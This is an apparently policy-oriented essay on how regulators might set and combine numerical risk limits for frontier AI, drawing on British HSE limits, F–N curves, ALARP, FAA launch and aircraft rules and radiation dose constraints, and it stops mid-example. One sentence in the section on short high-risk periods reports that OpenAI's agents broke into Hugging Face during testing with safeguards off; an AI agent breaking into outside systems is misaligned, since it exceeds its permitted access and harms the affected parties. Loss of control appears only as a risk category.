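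In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. They judged that 18 of these each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. Eighteen risks of exactly 10% add up to 180%, which can't be a probability. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

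The wording of the list may explain some of this. The categories overlap because they include competitive dynamics, which is more a cause of other harms than a harm in itself. The study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These thresholds equate one death with only $100,000, so many of the catastrophes the experts had in mind may have been financial.

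Results from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggest the opposite. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) estimated the risk of various disasters and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%. The medians for extinction caused by AI and by nuclear war were 0.38% and 0.074%, which add up to less than half of that total. Among the experts, the median total was 6%, and the medians for AI and nuclear war were 3% and 0.55%.

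This doesn't refute support theory. The total also included other causes, such as engineered pathogens and dangers nobody had listed. The participants answered both kinds of question, so unlike the doctors, they could notice if their own answers were inconsistent. The medians of skewed estimates also tend to add up to less than the median of the total. A fairer test would randomly assign forecasters to estimate either the total or its parts, and compare the means.

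A regulator can at least ask the same experts to estimate both the risk in each domain and the total, and to explain any difference. If an expert's domain estimates add up to 4% but their direct estimate of the total is 2%, they may have counted an overlap twice, forgotten a hazard when estimating the total, or given higher estimates because the hazards were listed separately. Their explanation would help the regulator decide which figure to use.

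### Whether to leave weak estimates out

The lognormal example seems to favour domain limits. A developer that halves the risk in the well-studied domain barely lowers the total. If each domain had a limit of 5 in 100,000, the well-studied one would pass at 2.7, regardless of the estimate for the other. Engineers in that domain could see whether their safeguards were working, and nobody could use a disputed guess about loss of control to dismiss good evidence about cyberattacks.

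But leaving the uncertain estimate out of the total doesn't remove the risk. It has the same effect as entering zero, which the assessors have no reason to believe is correct. The poorly understood domain's mean of 50 in 100,000 is also ten times the domain's own limit, so domain limits would stop the developer too, unless the developer used the median or set no limit for that domain.

The better objection is that the estimate may depend more on the analyst's choice of curve than on the risk. Because AI risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. In the example, the poorly understood domain alone exceeds the aggregate limit of 10 whether its mean is 50 or 25, so that finding deserves some weight. After the extra research, the total of 9.4 is so close to the limit that a slightly different curve could reverse the result,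 so a regulator should look further before treating it as a pass or a fail.

A developer that wants to pass might find it easier to choose a narrower curve than to make its models safer. To prevent this, a regulator could set the curve and the rule for combining experts' answers before anyone submits an estimate. It could also publish each domain's median, range and mean beside the total, so that readers could still see the good estimates and which domain accounts for most of the total.

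In some domains, experts may disagree so much that the mean of their estimates is not worth publishing. A capability threshold would then be a more practical trigger for safeguards than an estimated risk. The regulator should say openly that the total leaves out that domain, because a developer could stay within a total for cyber and biological risk and still have a high risk of losing control of its AI.

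## Individual and societal risk limits from hazardous industries

One in 1,000 a year has served as the example limit so far only because it is a convenient number. For chemical plants and nuclear reactors, governments have had to choose real ones, and they usually limit two things. Individual risk is the yearly chance that the activity kills a given person, such as someone who lives beside a chemical plant. Societal risk is the yearly chance that a single event kills many people. (Figures applied to AI in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

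### The British limits

Some of the best-known limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace risks in Britain. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Risks below a lower limit are broadly acceptable, and HSE doesn't usually ask for further precautions. People will tolerate risks between the two limits for the sake of the benefits, as long as whoever creates the risks keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

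| Yearly chance of death for one person | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The upper limits come from a document HSE wrote on nuclear power stations. Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, recommended that HSE write it. Some experts had thought the public couldn't follow such numbers or didn't want them, but HSE disagreed and published them.

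HSE calls these figures guidelines and admits that the upper limits rarely decide a case. Even in farming, forestry and fishing, only about one worker in 13,000 was killed at work in the year to 2000. Accidents with domestic gas killed about one member of the public in 1.5 million a year, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still enforced the gas rules firmly, because tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a much higher risk than average.

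HSE defines its societal risk limit at a single point, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived close to large industrial installations. After Parliament had discussed the risk and operators had made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

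In practice, the societal limit has been less binding than the individual ones. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of sites with major accident hazards and since withdrawn, said that HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk. It asked operators to adopt cheap measures voluntarily and to make larger improvements when they replaced old plant.

HSE is stricter about new housing near a hazardous site. It advises against most developments where the individual risk is above 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the upper limit for the public. Refusing permission costs much less than making an existing site safer. An AI regulator could for the same reason apply a stricter test before a release than after it, especially for open-weights models, which a developer can't recall.

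These limits are still current, though the government is reconsidering how the nuclear industry applies them. In June 2025 HSE said it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) then recommended that the government, not individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, an expert panel was due to report by June 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

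### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a risk is below the upper limit, British law requires a company to reduce it further "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), an employer may omit a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

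HSE's guidance for inspectors reduced the test to asking the operator what more it could do and why it hasn't done it. The guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It noted a suggestion that, close to the upper limit, a company might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. Suppose an AI safeguard costs £100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an event that kills 10 million people by one in a million. It prevents 10 expected deaths a year, worth £16.5 million. The safeguard would fail an ordinary cost–benefit test, but with a factor of ten the developer would have to spend up to £165 million, so it would have to adopt the safeguard.

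Under ALARP, a developer also could not treat a total limit as an allowance. The risk budget that Campos and colleagues propose would let a developer take on risk up to the total. Under ALARP, a developer with an estimated risk of 0.2 in 1,000 and a limit of one in 1,000 would still have to add every safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed.

But an ALARP duty without an upper limit would be too weak. HSE rejects rules based only on costs and benefits, partly because they set no upper bound on risk.

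ALARP is also harder to apply to AI than to a chemical plant. HSE expects companies to follow established good practice regardless of their risk estimates, and this is usually enough to satisfy ALARP. But HSE accepts that good practice may not yet exist for new or poorly studied hazards. Without it, an AI developer would have to show how much each safeguard reduces the risk, which requires the same uncertain estimates as a numerical limit.

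### An individual limit applied to the whole world

One chance in a million a year sounds very safe. But if AI developers could impose that risk on all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be large:

> 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths a year
>
> 10,000,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1,250 years between events that kill 10 million people

An event that kills 10 million people kills one person in 800 worldwide, so each person's risk of dying in it is 1/800 of the chance that it happens. The individual limit of one in a million per year therefore permits the event with a yearly probability of one in 1,250. HSE's upper limit for the public, one in 10,000 per year, would permit it once every 12.5 years on average.

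The same individual limit is much more protective around a chemical plant. If 10,000 people live nearby and each has a one-in-a-million yearly risk of being killed by the plant, it causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. If every death came from an accident that killed 50 people, there would be one such accident every 5,000 years, which is the frequency in HSE's societal criterion. The two limits happen to match for 10,000 neighbours, but they diverge as the exposed population grows. HSE notes that a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that society won't accept.

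The US nuclear safety goals have the same weakness when applied to the world. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set two numerical objectives in a 1986 policy statement. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

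The Commission's staff translate these objectives into yearly risks of about five in 10 million and two in a million. Applied to 8 billion people, the first would allow 4,000 expected deaths a year, which is equivalent to one event that kills 10 million people every 2,500 years. The cancer objective concerns a population but is still an average risk per person, and neither objective limits how many people one accident may kill. The early deaths from a reactor accident would mostly be among people living nearby, so the lack of such a limit matters less for reactors than for a pandemic, which can spread everywhere.

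An individual limit still protects people whom a societal limit could miss. Suppose an AI system that controls medical equipment gives each of 500 patients a one in 100 chance of being killed each year, in accidents that kill one patient at a time. No single event would kill 50 people, so HSE's societal criterion wouldn't apply. But each patient's risk would be 100 times HSE's upper limit for the public.

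### British and Dutch lines

Regulators can limit societal risk at many levels of severity with an F–N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of events that kill N or more people. To draw the curve, an assessor lists every possible accident with its frequency and death toll. For each N, the assessor adds up the frequencies of the accidents that would kill at least N people. A criterion line on the same graph sets the highest acceptable F for each N, and the activity passes if its curve never rises above the line.

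Both axes are usually logarithmic, so a line of this form appears straight:

> F(N) = C ÷ Nᵃ

The exponent a determines the slope. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer with a slope of −1 (a = 1) and a hundred times rarer with a slope of −2 (a = 2). A slope steeper than −1 reflects scale aversion, the view that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each.

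*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives only the point at 50 deaths, but in later guidance HSE assumed a slope of −1 through that point, which makes C equal to 0.01. The Dutch government adopted a slope of −2 for sites that handle dangerous substances. Its line allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years and accidents with 100 or more once in 10 million years. The government later used the line as a guide value, which local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons.

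| Deaths in one event, at least | British point, slope −1 | British point, slope −2 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in a billion |
| 10 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 trillion | 1 in 100 quadrillion |

The extended British line allows an event that kills 10 million people only once in a billion years. An individual risk limit of one in a million per year would allow the same event once in 1,250 years, so the British line is 800,000 times stricter. The Dutch line is 100 million times stricter than the British one. It allows such an event once in about seven million times the age of the universe, which has no practical meaning as a safety target.

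Even the British figure is open to doubt. HSE says its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A global pandemic resembles a chemical accident even less than those do. The extension also covers a 200,000-fold increase in deaths, so the choice between slopes of −1 and −2 changes the resulting limit by a factor of 200,000. No public decision about a risk of that size supports one slope over the other.

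Nature also causes events of this size much more often. By most estimates, the 1918 influenza pandemic and COVID-19 each killed more than 10 million people, so such events have happened about once every 60 years since 1900. HSE considers comparison with natural disasters one use of F–N curves. People may reasonably demand that a company's product be much safer than nature, but the British line would require it to be more than ten million times safer.

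Nobody could show that an AI developer met a limit of one in a billion a year. If there were a one in 1,000 chance that the analysts had missed something that made the yearly risk one in a million, that possibility alone would use up the whole limit. Forecasts are also far above such limits. For an event with at least 100,000 deaths, the British line allows one in 10 million a year, 30,000 times lower than the median expert's forecast of 0.3% in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of human-caused epidemics.

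At the top of the scale, the number of deaths may also stop being a good measure of harm. An event that killed everyone would kill 800 times as many people as one that killed 10 million, but it would also leave nobody to recover, and a straight line can't represent that difference.

The British criterion is more useful for smaller events. California's law on frontier AI covers incidents that kill more than 50 people, so a regulator could compare their frequency with HSE's one in 5,000 without extending the line. Extended twentyfold, to 1,000 deaths, the line allows one in 100,000 a year. The example limit in earlier sections, one in 1,000 a year for events of that size, is 100 times looser.

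### Adding hazard domains on one curve

An F–N curve already combines hazards, because F is the frequency of all accidents that kill N or more people, whatever their cause. An explosion and a toxic release at the same plant belong on the same curve. The frequencies can be added exactly, even when they are large, as long as the assessor counts each event once.

Suppose a regulator applies the British line to an AI developer with three hazard domains. The table gives the expected number of events per 100,000 years.

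| Illustrative events per 100,000 years | At least 1,000 deaths | At least 10,000 deaths | At least 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| Cyber | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| All three | 1.8 | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Highest permitted | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The risk from each domain alone stays below the line at every severity. The combined risk exceeds the line for events with at least 1,000 deaths and for those with at least 100,000, but not for those with at least 10,000. If the regulator drew a separate graph for each domain and applied the full line to each, the developer would pass all three tests even though its combined risk at 1,000 deaths was nearly twice the permitted level.

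The combined curve also guides action better than a single total. If the developer removed its cyber risk, the frequency of events with at least 1,000 deaths would fall from 1.8 to 1.2, still above the line. The excess at 100,000 deaths wouldn't change, because it comes entirely from the biological and autonomy domains.

British nuclear regulation applies the same principle to individual risk. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a 2026 draft from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), restates HSE's individual limits and applies them to risk from all sources, not just radiation. A worker's risk from a fall or a crane therefore counts toward the same limit as the risk from a reactor accident. The final version is expected in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future UK nuclear* (2026).

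### What counts as the installation

A line on an F–N graph also needs a defined unit to apply to. HSE's criterion covers a "single major industrial activity", meaning one for which assessors consider the risk as a whole. Examples are all the chemical plant that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A company therefore can't divide its site into ten units and claim the limit of one in 5,000 for each.

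But HSE's criterion doesn't limit the national total. Britain had about 1,400 major-hazard sites when HSE estimated their societal risk in the 2000s, and about 50 of them exceeded the criterion. If all 1,400 had been exactly at the limit, an accident would have killed at least 50 people every three or four years on average.

Nuclear regulators have argued for years about whether to limit the risk from each reactor or from the whole site. The American benchmark is one core-damage accident per 10,000 years for each reactor. A site with six reactors at that level would average one such accident about every 1,700 years if each accident affected only one reactor. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup power supplies at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three of its six reactors melted down. An analysis of one reactor at a time usually assumes that the neighbouring reactors are working normally,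 so it can leave out shared causes such as a flood, and the strain on a single emergency team. In Canada, the operator of the Pickering plant, where several reactors share safety systems, later produced a risk assessment for the whole site.

A strict site limit has a drawback too, because it could spread reactors across more places without reducing the national risk. A reactor added to an existing site has to fit within that site's limit, whereas a reactor on a new site gets a separate one. A limit on each reactor has a similar problem with small modular designs. Twelve small reactors would have twelve separate limits, even if together they contained no more fuel than one large reactor.

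In ONR's draft, the benchmarks for radiation dose to people outside the site apply to each facility separately. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, the draft uses the total risk from the whole site. ONR considers a total above one in 100,000 a year unacceptable, and it doesn't pursue further reductions below one in 10 million. The upper figure is a tenth of what the extended British line allows for 100 deaths.

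For AI, the installation could be a model, a developer or the whole industry. A limit on each model is the easiest to apply to a release decision, but it has the same weakness as a limit on each reactor, because several models can share the same safeguards and security. Treating the developer as the installation is closer to HSE's definition, because one company controls all its models and can reduce the risk from any of them.

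The case for an industry-wide limit is stronger for AI than for chemicals, because every AI developer puts the same people at risk. Someone in Britain may live near one or two chemical plants, and the other 1,400 hardly affect their risk. A pandemic started using any developer's model could reach all 8 billion people.

Suppose five developers have ten models each, and the limit is one in 100,000 a year for events with at least 1,000 deaths. Applied to each model, the limit would allow the industry one such event every 2,000 years on average. Applied to each developer, it would allow one every 20,000 years, and only a limit on the whole industry would keep the average at one every 100,000 years. An industry limit needs somebody with the authority to divide it among the companies and revise the shares when a new one enters the market. A limit on each developer is therefore easier to enforce,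 but a regulator should account for the number of developers when setting it.

The regulator must also decide how to treat short periods of high risk. ONR accepts these when they are unavoidable, but an operator can't justify one solely by its short duration or by averaging the risk over a longer time. AI developers have such periods when they switch off safeguards to test a model's full ability, as OpenAI had done before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the risk during one week of testing is 20 times normal, the average for the year rises by only 37%. A developer could therefore report a yearly figure within its limit without examining the risk during its most dangerous week.

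### Evans and Verlander's objection

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander (1997) argue that judging risks by criterion lines leads to inconsistent decisions. An activity fails this test if its F–N curve crosses the line at any point, however low the rest of the curve is. They still accept F–N curves as a way to display risk.

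Suppose a developer can release one of two models, and the regulator uses the extended British line. The first model causes only events that kill 1,000 people, at a rate of 1.5 per 100,000 years. The second causes only events that kill 100,000 people, at a rate of 1.5 per 10 million years. Both models fail, because the line allows one event per 100,000 years at the smaller size and one per 10 million years at the larger.

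Suppose the developer tosses a coin to decide which model to release. Before the toss, the expected frequency of each kind of event is half as high: about 0.76 events per 100,000 years with at least 1,000 deaths, and 0.75 events per 10 million years with at least 100,000 deaths. Both frequencies are within the line, so the plan passes, even though the developer is certain to release a model that the regulator would have refused.

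An activity can also pass the test while a less harmful one fails. A developer fails if its only possible accident would kill 1,000 people and has an expected frequency of 1.1 per 100,000 years, which amounts to 0.011 expected deaths a year. Another developer passes by staying 10% below the line at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, although it causes about 0.025 expected deaths a year, more than twice as many.

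Evans and Verlander would instead assign a measure of badness, or disutility, to each possible outcome, multiply it by the outcome's probability and add up the results. If the disutility of an outcome is its number of deaths, the sum is the expected number of deaths. A society especially averse to large disasters can give them extra weight. Either way, the coin toss can't turn two unacceptable options into an acceptable one, because its expected disutility lies between theirs.

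HSE's documents contain two replies, though neither answers the objection directly. First, HSE treats the criteria as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. It admits that F–N curves have drawbacks but has found them helpful "in the absence of much else". A regulator that treats a curve crossing the line as a reason for closer examination can recognise that the coin toss is a trick. Second, adding up different harms requires weights on which nobody agrees, for example for the death of a child compared with that of an elderly person. Evans and Verlander's method also depends on a choice of weights, because it counts every death equally.

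HSE later moved partway toward their position. In its guidance for inspectors, it noted that researchers had questioned giving extra mathematical weight to large accidents, and it preferred expected deaths for judging whether an operator had done enough. For AI, an F–N curve still has one advantage over a sum of expected deaths, because it shows a very uncertain estimate of an extreme event separately from the more reliable figures for smaller events. A regulator could use the curve to identify risks for closer study and expected deaths to compare safeguards, which would avoid most of the inconsistency.

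### Proposals for AI

Researchers have begun to recommend such criteria for AI, but no government or major developer appears to have adopted an F–N line. Koessler and colleagues draw on limits from nuclear power, aviation and other industries, most of which compare an estimated risk directly with a limit before making a decision. They identify US nuclear regulators as an exception, because those regulators use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that AI developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. An F–N line could be used in the same way. Analysts would work out which model abilities could push the curve over the line, and those abilities would trigger safeguards without a new risk estimate for every release.

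In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers should not set these limits. They rely on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr proposed an upper bound of about one death per 10,000 people a year for nuclear power, the same as HSE's limit for the public. He also thought that in a democracy technical experts should only measure the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using speculative existential risks and an arms race with China to justify lower safety standards, especially for military systems.

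They are wary of relying on societal risk alone. Starr associated this with autocratic and military organisations, and thought democracies used a mixture of individual and societal measures. That is a fair objection to judging AI only by its chance of killing millions, but it doesn't weaken the case for a societal limit alongside an individual one. An individual limit alone would permit an event that killed 10 million people once every 1,250 years, which few democracies would knowingly accept.

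More recent work has mostly focused on methods. Ziosi and colleagues describe several attempts to adapt risk analysis from nuclear power and aviation, including the framework by Campos and colleagues, but they consider the use of established methods in frontier AI comparatively limited. That framework's example of a tolerance is a yearly chance below 1% of economic damage on the scale of $500 million. At xAI's implied rate of $10 million per death, that damage equals 50 deaths. HSE's limit for an accident of that size is one in 5,000 a year, 50 times stricter. The example is fictional and the conversion is crude, but a developer that proposed 1% a year would have to explain why the public should accept more risk from an AI company than from a chemical plant.

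## Dividing a total among hazards

A regulator that has chosen a total limit can leave it undivided, so that a developer may use it on any mixture of hazards, or it can give each hazard a share. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has done both. In 2016 it merged three separate limits for rocket launches into one. When it certifies aircraft, it uses a limit that British regulators first derived by cutting a total into 100 equal parts. (AI figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

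### How three launch limits became one

A failed launch can hurt people on the ground in three main ways. Debris can hit them or explode, toxic propellant can drift over them, and a distant explosion can shatter their windows. The FAA measures each risk in expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure. A risk of 30 in a million means three casualties per 100,000 launches on average.

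The FAA's proposal to merge the limits, published in the Federal Register (2014), explains how they came to be separate. In 1999 the agency copied the Air Force's limit of 30 in a million, at first for debris only. A year later it proposed the same limit for all three hazards combined. Commenters objected that this was too strict, so in 2006 the FAA gave each hazard its own limit of 30 in a million, bringing the permitted total to 90 in a million.

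The agency had also considered a single limit higher than 30, and thought that assessing all the hazards together would be ideal. It gave three reasons for not doing so: it had no historical data to justify a higher number, the injuries were hard to add because the hazards injure people in different ways, and the cautious assumptions behind the estimates contradicted each other. For example, an analyst being cautious about blast assumes that everyone is indoors near glass, but an analyst being cautious about toxic gas assumes that some of the same people are outside.

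By 2014 the FAA thought it could answer all three points. The Air Force had carried out more than 5,000 launches under the limit of 30, and in 2010 it had switched to a limit of 100 for the three hazards combined. NASA made a similar change that year. Analysts already counted only injuries that reached at least level 3 ("serious") on a six-level medical scale, so a casualty meant the same thing for every hazard. The FAA suggested replacing cautious assumptions with realistic ones, and argued that any remaining error would be small because conditions that raise one risk usually lower another. For a SpaceX launch in 2012, the debris risk was between 98 and 121 in a million, the toxic risk was below 10 in a million and the blast risk was close to zero.

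The Federal Register notice also gives an example of the problem with separate limits. They allowed the launch of a rocket with a risk of 30 from each hazard, for a total of 90, but prohibited the launch of one with a debris risk of 31 and no other risk, which would injure only about a third as many people on average.

The FAA's final rule, *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016), set one limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards and left any other hazard to case-by-case decisions. The launch record supports that number less strongly than it seems to, because a record with no casualties is also consistent with a lower risk, such as 30 in a million. Over 5,000 launches, a risk of 100 in a million per launch would cause half a casualty on average, and a risk of 30 in a million would cause 0.15.

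The FAA denied that it was relying on a small number of past successes. It said that the Air Force and NASA had examined the data and found no need for a lower limit, and that Congress lets it regulate launches only as far as safety requires. AI regulators have no comparable record or expert consensus. The comparison between 90 and 31 doesn't depend on a record or a consensus, so it applies to AI as much as to rockets.

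### Rounding and waivers

The rule gives the limit to one significant digit, as 1 × 10⁻⁴, so an estimate of 149 in a million rounds down and passes, while 151 rounds up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and fails. In practice, the permitted total rose from 90 to 149 in a million, an increase of nearly two-thirds. The permitted risk from debris alone rose almost fivefold, from 30 to 149 in a million.

ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, called the difference between 100 and 149 "real and significant" and noted that the higher figure put the FAA's limit about 50% above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that nobody can estimate launch risk precisely enough to tell the two figures apart. Even for the Delta II, a rocket with nine failures in 227 launches, valid methods give estimates of the chance of failure on one mission from under 2% to over 4%.

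The FAA was right that the estimates are imprecise, but uncertainty alone is a poor reason to approve every doubtful launch. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, 149 could mean a true risk as low as about 75 or as high as about 300. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 × 10⁻⁵, which also has one significant digit but would exclude anything above 95. The FAA rejected this because it would still imply more precision than the estimates had.

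Rounding would matter even more for AI, where estimates are much rougher. If a regulator rounded risks to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, a developer with a risk of 3 in 1,000 a year would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000. A regulator should therefore publish its rounding rule with the limit.

The FAA expected the new rule to make 38 waivers unnecessary between 2016 and 2025. Each request would have taken a company 1,717 to 2,443 hours of engineering time, and the agency 1,040 to 3,120 hours to process. The estimated saving over the ten years was $8.3 million to $16.7 million.

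Every commercial mission to the International Space Station had needed a waiver, so the old published limit was also misleading about how much risk the FAA accepted. The rocket company Blue Origin therefore asked for a limit of 1,000 in a million, because government launch sites had allowed some reentries at that level. The FAA refused, reasoning that a regulator's ordinary limit should be stricter than what it will accept in unusual circumstances.

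### The Falcon 9 waiver

In December 2015, SpaceX planned to launch satellites on a Falcon 9 rocket and fly its first stage back to Cape Canaveral. No orbital rocket of this kind had returned to its launch site this way before. According to the FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016), the Air Force initially estimated the risk at 118 in a million. Evacuating visitors, journalists and non-essential staff from the Cape lowered the estimate to as low as 86 in a million.

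Almost all of the 86 came from debris. The ascent and return accounted for 76, most of it from the return, and the flight over Europe for another 7. Disposing of the upper stage in the Pacific added less than 3. The launch's debris risk was nearly three times the FAA's limit, but its total risk was within the Air Force's combined limit. The FAA waived its debris limit on condition that the total stayed at or below 100 and the toxic and blast risks at or below 30 each.

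| Limit on expected casualties, per million launches | Before evacuation (118) | After evacuation (86) |
|---|---|---|
| FAA until 2016: 30 for debris | Over | Over |
| Air Force: 100 for all three hazards | Over | Within |
| FAA from 2016: 100 for all three, rounded | Within | Within |

Under the separate limits, SpaceX had an allowance of 60 for toxic release and blast that it hardly needed and couldn't transfer to debris. With a combined limit, it could use that allowance to test a reusable rocket stage, which the FAA thought might make launches cheaper.

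The case also shows how loose rounding can weaken a limit. Under the 2016 rule, SpaceX would not have needed a waiver, but the FAA's combined limit would not have required the evacuation either, because 118 × 10⁻⁶ also rounds to 1 × 10⁻⁴. Only the Air Force's stricter limit would have required it.

### What the FAA kept separate

The 2016 rule combined the three hazards only when measuring the risk to the public as a whole. For an expendable rocket, the risk to any one person could still be up to one in a million per launch from each hazard, or three in a million in total. For a reusable vehicle, the limit was one in a million for the whole mission. ACTA objected to the inconsistency, but the FAA said it lacked the data to justify a change. The FAA had never waived an individual limit, and it refused when a company asked it to, because operators can almost always protect one person by reasonable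 means.

The FAA also set separate limits for launch and reentry, which had shared a debris limit of 30. It had originally rejected separate limits because they would allow a total of 60. It now allowed 100 for each phase, so a mission with both could reach 200 even before rounding.

The FAA had several reasons for setting separate limits for launch and reentry. After a launch, the operator checks the spacecraft's condition before deciding whether to bring it back, and a different company may be in charge by then. Under a shared limit, a launch that used the whole allowance left nothing for the reentry. The two phases also generally endanger different people. A launch mainly threatens those near the site or under the flight path, while the risk from a reentry spreads across a wide band of the Earth. The FAA kept a single limit for suborbital flights, which come down within minutes regardless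 of any decision by the operator.

ACTA noticed that neither limit covers a spacecraft that fails its check, can't be repaired, and eventually falls out of orbit uncontrolled. The FAA agreed, but said the law allows it to license only deliberate reentries. Separate limits on the training and the release of an AI model could leave the same kind of gap. For example, neither might cover the theft of a model that a developer has finished training but decided not to release.

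### One in a billion for aircraft

Aircraft regulators set a total limit and divided it among hazards. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, traces the method to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British Civil Aviation Authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. It concluded that all hazards from these systems together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

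To check this total directly, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the FAA describes as "an onerous and somewhat impractical task". The British regulators instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions, or ways its systems can fail, that would be catastrophic. They gave each an equal share:

> 1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight hour

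Vincent (2021) gives a different starting point in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*. He says there were about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and that regulators chose a target to improve on that rate. In both accounts, the figure for all systems is one in 10 million, which is then divided by 100.

The familiar figure of one in a billion is therefore a limit on each failure condition, not on the whole aircraft. Campos and colleagues convert it to one failure per 114,155 years of continuous flight, which also applies to a single condition. An aircraft with 100 conditions at the limit would average one catastrophic failure about every 1,140 years of continuous flight.

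With more than 100 conditions, the total can exceed what the regulators intended, because the limit on each one stays the same. An aircraft with 200 conditions at the limit would have twice the intended risk, and one with 1,000 would reach one catastrophic failure per million hours, the British estimate for severe accidents from all causes. Under the FAA's guidance, a result of up to three in a billion is also close enough to the limit of one in a billion, so even 100 conditions could triple the intended total. As with hazard domains, splitting one condition into two would double its allowance.

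The actual total may be much lower, since many conditions are probably well below the limit. The FAA also doesn't rely on the number alone. It doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, and it doesn't accept a calculation as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency says its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. But wrong assumptions are discovered late if they only come to light through accidents and incidents. Vincent observes that no systematic process checks whether the assumptions made at certification stay valid throughout an aircraft's life, and suggests using operational data to check them.

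Dividing an AI risk limit by an assumed number of pathways would be less reliable. Suppose a regulator assumes there are ten pathways to a biological catastrophe and gives each a tenth of the biological limit. If attackers find 25, the permitted risk is two and a half times what the regulator intended. An aircraft's designers know which systems they have installed, but nobody has a complete list of what attackers might try, and AI has no long service record that could reveal the mistake. A few broad domains are easier to count, and a regulator can add their risks together to check the total.

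### Radiation limits and constraints

Radiation protection uses both a total dose limit and a lower figure for each source. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations are the basis of most national rules, set out the current system in Publication 103 (2007). It recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together. This dose limit excludes natural background radiation and a patient's own medical treatment.

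For each source, the ICRP recommends a dose constraint, set below the dose limit, for operators to use when planning protection. For radioactive waste disposal it is about 0.3 millisieverts a year. Someone who received that much from a waste site would still have 0.7 millisieverts of the limit left for other sources. Operators must also reduce doses below the constraint where they reasonably can. Exceeding the constraint is a reason to review the protection but, unlike exceeding the dose limit, it isn't a breach.

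The constraints don't have to add up to the limit. Four sources at 0.3 millisieverts each would give a person 1.2, which is over the limit, but few people live close enough to four major sources for this to happen. The same reasoning doesn't work for AI, because one person can be at risk from a pandemic, a cyberattack and a model outside human control in the same year, and from several developers. An AI regulator would have to make the shares add up to the total or check the combined risk separately.

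### Three ways to divide a total

Suppose a developer has a total limit of 4 in 10,000 a year for cyber and chemical risk. Let r₁ be the cyber risk and r₂ the chemical risk, both per 10,000 per year. The lower the risk, the more the safeguards cost. In hundreds of millions of dollars a year, the cost is:

> cost = 9/r₁ + 1/r₂, where r₁ + r₂ = 4

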